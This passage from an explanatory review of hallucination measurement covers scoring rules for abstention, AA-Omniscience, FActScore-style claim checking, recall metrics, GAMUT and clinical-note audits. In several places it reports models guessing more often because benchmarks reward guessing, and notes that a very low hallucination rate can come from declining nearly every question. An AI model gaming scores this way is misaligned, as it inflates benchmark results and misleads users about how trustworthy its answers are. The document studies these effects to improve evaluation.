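A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for declining. If a correct answer earns 1, declining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should answer when p is greater than t. Subtracting t from all three scores and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which is the penalty system with L = t/(1 − t). Offering 75% credit for "I don't know" is therefore equivalent to deducting 3 points for a wrong answer.

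F1 discourages guessing only weakly. For a quiz, it equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of attempted and total questions, so a guess raises it on average whenever the chance of being right is greater than half the current F1. At GPT-5-mini's F1 of 0.30, that threshold is 15%, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right would improve the score on average.

Most tests don't penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found nine that give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade chat replies out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could earn a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some hallucinations earns a 5 or 6. One of the nine, *Humanity's Last Exam*, also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. This match doesn't measure hallucination,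 because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would score perfectly.

### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can't apply the rule for guessing unless it is given the penalty. Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it includes the scoring for errors and abstentions, and "closed rubric" if it doesn't. Their experiment tested which format would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucinations.

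They gave SimpleQA to four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In what they call a mitigation, the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first one. Otherwise it answered "I don't know".

The next table shows the effect of the mitigation with closed rubrics. Kalai and colleagues report the accuracy and the net score, and subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. Some figures may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

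| Closed rubric, % of questions | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 |
| with mitigation | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 |
| with mitigation | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 |
| with mitigation | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 |
| with mitigation | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The mitigation removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some right ones. For GPT-5 it removed about four wrong answers for every right one, but for Gemini 3 Pro it removed only about two. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it for all four models.

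Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring to each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They expressed each penalty as the equivalent reward for abstaining. These are the scores per 100 questions for the two lower penalties, first without the mitigation and then with it:

| | Penalty 0, not stated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
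| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

When the question stated the scoring, the mitigation helped every model at every penalty, including 3 and 9. The mitigation was different at a penalty of 0. Abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The small gains at that penalty came from a second try, not from abstention. Kalai and colleagues could reasonably reply that this is the advantage of an open rubric, since a technique can adapt to the scoring only if the question states it.

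Stating the penalty also helped without any mitigation. At a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22, about as much as the mitigation did with a closed rubric. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 7 to 14 with either method. The mitigation helped GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro more than stating the penalty did.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the mitigation, so they would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of L, a score is negative exactly when precision, the share of given answers that are right, is below L/(1 + L). So fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right when the threshold was 75%, and fewer than 90% when it was 90%. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough to avoid negative scores.

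Kalai and colleagues also reran the comparison between the two small models. With a closed rubric, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. When they added to the question that only correct answers counted and that the model should guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8% and o4-mini's fell to 20.2%. So o4-mini's lead had come from guessing more often, not from greater knowledge.

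When told to guess in the rerun, GPT-5-mini attempted another 61.7% of the questions. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its errors by 55.9, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. The model had withheld some correct answers by declining, but declining was still the better choice under any of the penalties above zero.

Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalize costs, so the experiment is a poor guide to which of the four models is best. They also concede that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. An open rubric tests whether a model can follow a stated threshold, not whether it will choose a sensible one when a patient asks about a drug.

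### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs another short-answer test, which penalizes errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and Jackson and colleagues kept those that were hard for current models. The models answer without documents or search tools. They are told to give only the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but they aren't told the size of the penalty.

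The test has a fourth grade, "partially correct". One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a table counts as not attempted.

The boundaries between the grades are somewhat arbitrary. In another grading example, the answer "1.5" is graded incorrect because the full version number is 1.5.0. In a third, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a famous thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This is graded as not attempted, although Ginet is the right answer.

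If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then:

- net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)
- accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues consider this a weakness of the measure and suggest that a later version might halve the penalty, which would lower the threshold for guessing from 50% to 33% confidence.

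GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Within a year, the best scores on the same questions were far higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, which gives a net score of about 43. Compared with Claude Opus 4.1, it gave about 31 more right answers per hundred questions but only about 7 fewer wrong ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering more questions correctly, and little came from declining to answer instead of giving a wrong answer.

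Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and drops the 600 that were public and those that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. According to the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

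### What a hallucination rate divides by

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the model hallucinates "4.2% on factual questions". This rate is calculated only over the questions that the model did not get right, so it does not mean that the model gives about four wrong answers per hundred questions.

Voss also describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. If Gemini 4 Carbon gets exactly 45% right, 4.2% of the other 55 questions per hundred is 2.3, so it would give about 2 wrong answers and leave about 53 questions unanswered or only partly answered. Its accuracy may well be higher, but it can't be much above 66%, because its net score would then be among the top three, which all belong to Claude Fable 5.2. At 66% it would give between 1 and 2 wrong answers and leave about 33 questions without a full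 answer, so omissions far outnumber false statements in both cases.

The same article reports that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex questions. On the Artificial Analysis results page, the 22% for Grok 4.20 is again a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

For Claude Fable 5.2, the published accuracy and net score imply about 12 wrong answers per hundred questions (79 − 67). It fails to get 21 right, so its hallucination rate is roughly 12/21, or 57%. This table shows how much the denominator matters, ignoring partial answers:

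| Wrong answers as a share of | all questions | attempted questions | questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (SimpleQA) | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini (SimpleQA) | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (AA-Omniscience v1.1) | 12% | 13% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, if 45% correct (AA-Omniscience v1.1) | 2.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |

All three shares are called the hallucination rate or something similar. Kalai and colleagues use the first when they equate o4-mini's 75% error rate with its rate of hallucination. The second is one minus precision, and is probably what a reader wants to know about an answer they have been given. The third is a useful estimate of how often a model answers instead of declining when it can't answer correctly, but it can change even when that tendency doesn't.

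Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate by the third measure is 10/50, or 20%. It then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, so it now gets 80 right and 10 wrong and declines 10. It makes the same false statements, but its hallucination rate rises to 10/20, or 50%.

A smaller change of this kind occurred between two real models. Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. Wrong answers per hundred questions rose only from 22.0 to 23.8. Fable 5.1 did guess more, but the nine-point rise in its hallucination rate exaggerates the change. The two models' net scores are level because the newer one gained as many right answers as wrong ones. Similarly, The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than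 its predecessor on the test, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

Because of the denominator, a model's overall score can even fall when it learns more. Accuracy counts for 10% of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, and the share of non-hallucinations (100% minus the hallucination rate) counts for 5%. Suppose that, in every hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answer to one that it now declines. The extra point of accuracy would add 0.10 to its index, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, about 3 points, which would subtract 0.14. Its index would fall by about 0.04, even though it made no new false statements.

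A model can also easily get a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. In the last results for the old question set on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, almost certainly because it declined nearly every question. GPT-6 Astra had the best net score, 44. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Gemini 3 Pro first for both accuracy and net score, even though its hallucination rate was 88%.

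The net score avoids these problems with the denominator, but it fixes the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. At that penalty, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Gemini 4 Carbon, if its accuracy is 45%, scores about 43. At a penalty of 9, the same answers would give Fable 5.2 about −29 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 24, though Fable 5.2 might have declined more questions if its instructions had mentioned such a penalty. Someone who wants help remembering a fact they can easily check would do better with Fable 5.2, while someone who will act on the answer without checking it might prefer Gemini 4 Carbon. Publishing the counts of right, wrong, partial and declined answers would let readers apply their own penalty.

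### Long answers and supplied documents

The questions in a quiz determine which facts the model has to provide, but the content of a long answer is largely up to the model, which can leave out a difficult point without declining to answer. A reply about amlodipine might give the right dose but omit when to stop taking the drug. That reply would be correct on a quiz that asks only for the dose. Short-answer tests detect an omission only when the whole answer is missing or wrong, so they can't measure the omissions that matter most in a summary or a letter.

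The two tests also can't show whether a model sticks to a source, because they check claims against the facts and supply no document. They measure what a model has memorised and how well it judges its own memory. A model with an excellent memory could still add a stroke to the father's history, while one that remembers little might copy the doctor's letter faithfully. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but few hallucinations, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 (16% accuracy, 26% hallucination rate), may work well with search tools because they can tell when they need to look something up. Their suggestion is plausible, but a test without search tools can't confirm it.

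Every question in these tests has an answer, so declining is at best a harmless omission. A model could therefore do well on them and still invent details about a bookshop that does not exist. The questions are also much harder than most of what people ask. When Artificial Analysis removed the easy ones for version 1.1, most models' scores fell. A rate from such a test can help compare two models on the same questions, but a user can't infer from it how many of a chatbot's everyday answers will be false.

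## Tests with long answers: counting false claims and missing facts

A long answer usually mixes true statements with false ones and leaves some things out, so a single mark of "correct" or "incorrect" describes it poorly. Researchers check it piece by piece instead. The full method has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims. "She takes 10 mg of amlodipine and her father had a stroke" becomes two claims.
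2. Look for evidence about each claim in a document, an encyclopedia or web search results.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim. The share of claims with support is the answer's precision.
4. Go through a list of reference facts and mark the ones that the answer contains. That share is its recall.

The first three steps need only the answer and some evidence. The fourth step, which many tests leave out, needs someone to decide what a good answer contains.

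*XQDT* (2026), a method for checking text that a program writes from data, sorts the items into correct, incorrect, extra and omitted. The doctor's note has six correct items, one incorrect (the dose), one extra (the stroke) and three omitted. These counts are more useful than precision and recall alone because they show whether a dose is missing or wrong.

### FActScore and its successors

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) used the first three steps to test biographies. They asked three systems for a short biography of each of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Freelancers split the biographies into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. Other freelancers then labelled each fact as supported by Wikipedia, not supported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 per biography. Checking whole sentences would have been less precise, because 40% of ChatGPT's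 sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

A system's FActScore is the share of facts in each biography that are supported, averaged over all its biographies. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Those systems are obsolete, but newer tests still have some of FActScore's weaknesses.

FActScore's main limitation is that it ignores omissions. ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies, and these don't count towards its score. All three systems would probably have scored higher if they had stopped early, because their precision fell towards the end of the biographies. Min and colleagues acknowledged the problem and left measuring recall to later work.

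The score also counts irrelevant facts as failures. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person. The published percentages imply that it would have scored about 85% if irrelevant facts had been left out.

An unsupported claim may be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that 13 contradicted Wikipedia. One of these was that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been his league's pitcher of the year, when he had been its pitcher of the week. Most of the others were subjective or had no match on the relevant Wikipedia page, and the annotators had mislabeled three.

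In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found even fewer contradictions using a wider range of prompts. Their annotators compared 320 claims with Google search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. Song and colleagues then merged the last two groups as "unsupported". When a test of this kind reports that 45% of claims are unsupported, the search results may contradict very few of them.

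How a program splits an answer into claims also affects the answer's score. Song and colleagues found that an earlier program had split one description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. It had also extracted the claim "3.2 is a number". Trivial claims like these can raise precision without making the answer more accurate. Song and colleagues' program extracts only verifiable claims and skips advice, opinions and fiction.

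### A target number of facts

The simplest way to add recall is to set a target for how much an answer should contain. Jerry Wei and colleagues did this in 2024 for LongFact, a collection of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. If an answer has S supported claims and the target is K, then:

- recall@K = S/K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

For example, an answer with 15 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.75. If K is 30, its recall is 0.50 and its F1@K is 0.60.

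*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that recall is measured against a number, K, instead of a list of facts because nobody can define the complete set of facts that an answer to an open question should contain. But a number can't show which facts are missing. The doctor's note has six supported claims, so its recall is 0.60 if K is 10. If the model drops the patient's dizziness and adds that she doesn't smoke, the recall is still 0.60, although the note no longer mentions why she came. If K is 6, the recall is 1.00 and the note counts as complete, even though it omits the penicillin allergy.

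The choice of K is also somewhat arbitrary. Song and colleagues set it, for each type of prompt, to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, so a model's recall depends on which other models are tested. If several models that give short answers are added, K falls and the other models' recall can rise, even though their answers haven't changed.

A model can also reach the target by padding, since any supported claim counts. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, compared five training methods with a score of this kind. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. The choice of K, the source of evidence and the judge model each changed the results more than any training method did. F1@K can still help compare models under identical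 conditions, but it's a poor estimate of how complete an answer is.

### Lists of reference facts

People who evaluate summaries listed reference facts long before today's chatbots. In the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, several people summarise the same text, and each piece of information earns a point for every summary that contains it.

Suppose four doctors summarise the patient's letter. All four include the allergy and the dose, but only one mentions that she doesn't smoke. The allergy and the dose are worth 4 points each, and her smoking status is worth 1. A new summary's score is its total divided by the highest total possible with the same number of facts. A summary with only the allergy and her smoking status would score 5/8.

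The Pyramid method handles disagreement between competent people sensibly, by using it to measure importance. But it takes a lot of work, since each text needs several human summaries. Min and colleagues liken their atomic facts to the method's units, but they used the facts only to measure precision.

"Nuggets" come from tests of question-answering systems in the early 2000s. At TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, assessors listed nuggets, the short facts that would help to answer a question, and marked each as vital or acceptable. Leaving out a nugget lowered a system's recall only if the nugget was vital. AutoNuggetizer, a program from 2025, uses language models to automate this process.

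Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, start from a set of background texts that they assume contain everything important. An answer's comprehensiveness is the share of the relevant statements in those texts that it covers. They tried three ways of finding the rest:

- **Comparing statements.** A model splits the answer and the texts into statements, discards the irrelevant ones and tests whether one statement implies another. With 10 statements in the answer and 40 in the texts, this takes 2,360 comparisons.
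- **Asking questions.** A model writes questions about the content, answers each one from the texts and again from the answer, and compares the results.
- **Asking directly.** A model reads everything at once and lists what the answer covers and what it lacks.

The simplest method did best in a human check of 50 examples. Its lists were fully correct 88% of the time, compared with 66% for the questions and 48% for the comparisons.

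Dejl and colleagues then gave several models 500 questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, each with three web pages, and told them to answer comprehensively. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, covered 71% of the relevant statements by the question method and 83% by the direct method, so the same answers omitted either 29% or 17%. Dejl and colleagues think the question method gives a lower score because it divides the texts into smaller facts.

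Dejl and colleagues note that the background texts can be wrong. If Germain's hot-dog page were one of them, a model would lose marks for leaving out the false title it gives him.

The amount of text used to compile the reference facts can also affect recall. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, ask models for everything they know about each of 10,000 subjects from Wikipedia. They compare the output with an average of 110 reference facts per subject, taken from the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. In a sample of 100 subjects, 20 pages contained 55% of the information in 50 pages and 41% of that in 200. Using more pages would have produced a longer list of facts, and probably lower recall for the same output.

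Giordano and Razniewski also tested their precision check on reference facts from Wikipedia, and only 91.5% of them passed, so even a model that copied those facts exactly would appear to make some unsupported claims. In experiments with three models, forcing the output into a standard format raised precision substantially but lowered recall. Prompts meant to trade one for the other had little effect. Their test also includes 100 things that do not exist, such as an underground railway in Dresden, for which the correct output is an empty list.

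Experts can write the list instead, but their answers have omissions too. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares models' long answers about research papers on microbes and cancer with experts' answers. Across 75 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 68 omissions and no hallucinations or distortions, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had 64 omissions and 2 hallucinations or distortions. Gemini 2.5 Pro also provided 51 pieces of information that the papers supported and the experts had left out, so the experts would have had 51 omissions if the reference list had been drawn from both sets of answers.

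All these counts give every missing fact the same weight. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts judged answers about research in their fields, and all ten brought up incompleteness unprompted. One answer about the limitations of a technical approach left out its exponential scaling, the main limitation behind all its other computational problems. If the answer were scored against a list of ten limitations, that omission would lower recall by only a tenth.

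### Weighting facts by importance

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, give important facts more weight when measuring recall. Their program retrieves documents about a prompt, extracts facts from them and removes duplicates to make a list. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the prompt and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The program rescales both ratings to 0–1 and adds them to get the fact's weight. Weighted recall is the total weight of the listed facts that appear in the answer divided by the total weight of all the facts on the list.

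Suppose the list has two facts. The penicillin allergy gets 5 for both ratings, so its weight is 2, and the smoking gets 2 for both, so its weight is 0.5. An answer that includes only one of these facts has a plain recall of 50%. Its weighted recall is 80% if that fact is the allergy and 20% if it is the smoking.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of prompts: the 183 biographies from FActScore, 200 prompts from LongFact and 200 from LongForm, a collection of writing tasks derived from existing documents. These are the results with all facts weighted equally:

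| Precision / recall, % | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 / 5.0 | 35.9 / 30.3 | 22.7 / 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 / 9.9 | 34.4 / 31.8 | 27.7 / 8.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.3 / 3.0 | 36.5 / 34.7 | 20.1 / 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 / 4.8 | 35.5 / 37.9 | 20.7 / 6.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3 / 9.1 | 38.6 / 42.6 | 33.4 / 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 / 10.9 | 28.6 / 44.4 | 24.5 / 8.3 |

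(The text of the paper gives GPT-4o-mini an F1 of 44.4% and the lowest precision on LongFact. According to the paper's own table, its F1 is 36.8% and its precision is the highest.)

The low precision for biographies, between 6% and 14%, is more likely due to the evidence used to check the claims than to GPT-4o-mini itself. ChatGPT scored 58% on the same 183 people in 2023, and GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to be four times worse. Jafari and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the documents that their program retrieved support it. If those documents don't mention a person's second marriage, a correct claim about it counts as "not supported".

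"Not supported" was the largest category for every model on every set of prompts, and a smaller share of claims contradicted the evidence. If the evidence is accurate, the share of false claims lies between the contradicted share and the sum of the contradicted and unsupported shares, which is a very wide range for biographies.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do substantially better on precision than on recall. This is true of all six models on the biographies and on LongForm, but Mistral, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini have higher recall than precision on LongFact, where average recall is about 37% and average precision about 35%.

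The precision and recall percentages may not be comparable. If a researcher retrieves more documents, the documents will support more of a model's claims, so precision goes up. They will also contain more facts that the model left out, so recall tends to go down. Which percentage is lower therefore depends partly on how much evidence the researcher collects.

The instructions for extracting facts probably lower recall as well. They tell the model to choose facts that offer new insights or "something unusual about the topic" and to avoid general statements. In the accompanying example, the facts extracted from a passage about the actor Adam Brody include his date of birth, his breakout role, an award and a nomination, but not that he is an American actor, so a biography that says this gets no credit for it.

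The LongFact results show that writing more can lower precision while adding little recall. Gemini made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38, but Gemini's recall was only 2 points higher and its precision was 10 points lower. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the shortest answers, about 30 claims each, and had the lowest recall. Its precision was also lower than GPT-4o-mini's, so longer answers aren't always worse.

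Jafari and colleagues ranked the facts by importance and found that models were relatively good at including the few most important ones but less reliable on the full list. This is reassuring if the importance ratings are sound. However, a model assigned them, and it might overlook an allergy for the same reason that the model under test does.

### GAMUT

A list of required facts doesn't suit every question. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, two good answers may name entirely different dishes. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMUT, a test designed at Meta that allows for this. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them from smart glasses. A typical question asks what a dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it.

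Each question has a checklist of about 15 items. Some are single facts, and others concern the order of steps in a process. If a question has seven acceptable dishes as answers, for example, one item requires at least two of them, and seven less important items each give extra credit for one dish. Items critical to the answer normally make up 60% of the final score, valuable items 30% and items that provide context 10%.

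A model judges each check as met (M), partially met (P), missing (S) or contradicted (C). The score for a tier is:

(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

An answer that meets six of ten checks and misses four scores 6/10, or 0.60. An answer that meets seven and contradicts three scores (7 − 6)/(7 + 6), or 0.08, although it gets more facts right. Even an answer that meets nine checks and contradicts only one scores 0.64, barely more than the answer with four omissions.

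Under this formula, if the first answer fills one of its four gaps with a correct guess, its score rises from 0.60 to 0.70. If the guess is wrong, the score falls to 0.36. A guess therefore raises the score on average only if it has more than about a 70% chance of being right.

Chen and colleagues tested 14 models. This table shows eight of them, with the overall score and the share of checks that received each verdict. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how often a model was wrong when it addressed a point, so it leaves out checks where the point was missing from the answer.

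| Model | Score | Met | Partially met | Missing | Contradicted | Contradicted, % of checks addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.9 | 54.9% | 12.1% | 28.5% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 49.2% | 12.9% | 32.6% | 5.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 39.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
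| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 29.7% | 12.6% | 54.3% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 39.4% | 12.1% | 39.8% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 14.2% | 9.2% | 68.3% | 8.3% | 26.2% |

Each of the 14 models misses more than four times as many checks as it contradicts. On a typical question with 15 checks, Gemini 3.1 Pro misses about four and contradicts fewer than one.

Some of those missing checks are omissions that a user wouldn't mind. About three-fifths of the checks belong to the two less important tiers, and few people would want an answer that named all seven dishes. Some of the errors come from failing to recognise what is in the photograph. When Chen and colleagues named the subject in the question and removed the photograph, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 58.7 to 73.7.

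A low share of contradictions can mean that a model's answers cover little. GPT-4o's answers contradict fewer checks than Gemini 3.1 Pro's (3.4% against 4.1%), but they miss nearly twice as many and are wrong more often on the points they address.

Claude Opus 4.8 contradicts about 2 fewer checks per hundred than Gemini 3 Flash but misses about 10 more. It is also wrong less often on the points it addresses, so its lower error count is not only a result of leaving more out. Gemini 3 Flash has the higher score, but this depends on the penalty. When the formula is applied to the overall percentages, ignoring the tiers, Gemini 3 Flash leads by 0.50 to 0.46 with a penalty of 2, and Claude Opus 4.8 leads by 0.39 to 0.38 with a penalty of 4.

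The two versions of Claude Opus differ in a similar way. Version 4.8 contradicts half as many checks as version 4.6, but per hundred checks it misses 6 more and meets 4 fewer. It still scores higher because the test penalizes contradictions. Without the photographs, version 4.6 leads by 62.1 to 59.9. This may be because caution helps a model more when it isn't sure what it is looking at than when it has been told.

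*RubberDuckBench* (2026), a test of AI coding assistants, shows a similar pattern. Its graders also deduct more for hallucinations than for omissions. OpenAI's o3 was one of the best models overall, yet 10 of its 15 answers contained hallucinations. Four models hallucinated in only six or seven answers, but three of them had lower overall scores, mostly because they left things out. The fourth, Grok 4, hallucinated least and was still among the best. With only 15 questions per model, chance may explain much of the differences.

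GAMUT may favour Gemini, because Gemini 3.1 Pro helped to write the questions, researched and drafted the checklists, and judged the answers. Chen and colleagues repeated the judging with Claude Opus 4.8 and got the same ranking, so any bias probably does not come from the judge. But a model may score higher on a checklist it drafted, because it is likely to include the same facts in its answer. Human annotators revised the checklists, which should reduce this advantage but may not remove it. None of the 14 models is from the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable families, so the percentages are for an earlier generation of models.

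The checklist doesn't measure hallucination in general, because a false statement counts against a model only if it conflicts with one of the checks. Naming a dish that isn't on the list "neither helps nor hurts". An answer about jollof rice could meet every check, add an invented story about the chef who created the dish, and still get a perfect score. Splitting the answer into claims and looking for evidence for each would probably show that the story has no support.

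## Expert review of AI-written medical notes and advice

Medicine provides the best side-by-side counts of hallucinations and omissions. A doctor can compare an AI-written note with a transcript of the consultation, mark what it adds and leaves out, and judge how much harm each error could do. Specialists can check medical advice in a similar way if they first agree on what a good answer would recommend. Reiter knows of no other field where researchers have claimed that omissions are a bigger problem than hallucinations.

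### Notes from mock consultations

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments run at Tortus AI, a company whose product writes clinical notes. Each experiment produced notes for 25 transcripts, nearly all of mock primary care consultations. GPT-4 wrote most of the notes. The experiments differed in the prompt or the steps the model followed.

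Fifty doctors reviewed 450 notes for £5 a note, and two of them read each one. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. They marked a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment unless someone corrected it. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

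The last two rows of this table are calculated from the others.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.2 | 0.6 |

There were nine omissions for every hallucination, although the two percentages differ by a factor of only a little more than two. The percentages have different denominators. Asgari and colleagues divided the hallucinations by the number of sentences in the notes, which averaged 29 per note, and the omissions by the number of sentences in the transcripts, which averaged 110 per transcript. If they had divided the omissions by the number of sentences in the notes, the omission rate would have been 13.2%.

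The 3.45% omission rate is also a poor measure of recall, because a transcript contains greetings, small talk and questions that no note should include. If only 40 of the 110 sentences in a consultation matter clinically, omitting 3.8 of them would mean a recall of about 90%, not the 97% that the published rate might suggest. Counts per note are a better basis for comparison, but still a rough one, because a patient may describe one symptom over several sentences and a single sentence in a note may contain several facts.

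Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to affect care. This is true of individual errors, since 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors (77%).

Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were inventions, 56 contradicted something said in the consultation, 33 mixed up unrelated topics and 20 gave a cause that nobody had mentioned. Asgari and colleagues worry most about the contradictions, which appeared mainly in the plan, the part of a note that sets out next steps for other clinicians. Major omissions were rarest in the plan. More than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem, and another 35% involved background such as past illnesses, medicines, allergies and smoking.

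Asgari and colleagues rated risk by adapting a method for certifying medical devices. It combines the likelihood of an error with its worst plausible consequence, which ranges from a minor injury with a quick recovery to the deaths of several patients. The method is sensible, but 25 notes are too few to use every likelihood category, because the lowest is for errors that occur less than 1% of the time and a single error in 25 notes is already 4%.

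The overall rates are averages across 18 set-ups, so they don't describe any one product. One set-up started from a deliberately faulty note, and in another clinicians wrote the notes themselves. One unsuccessful experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4.

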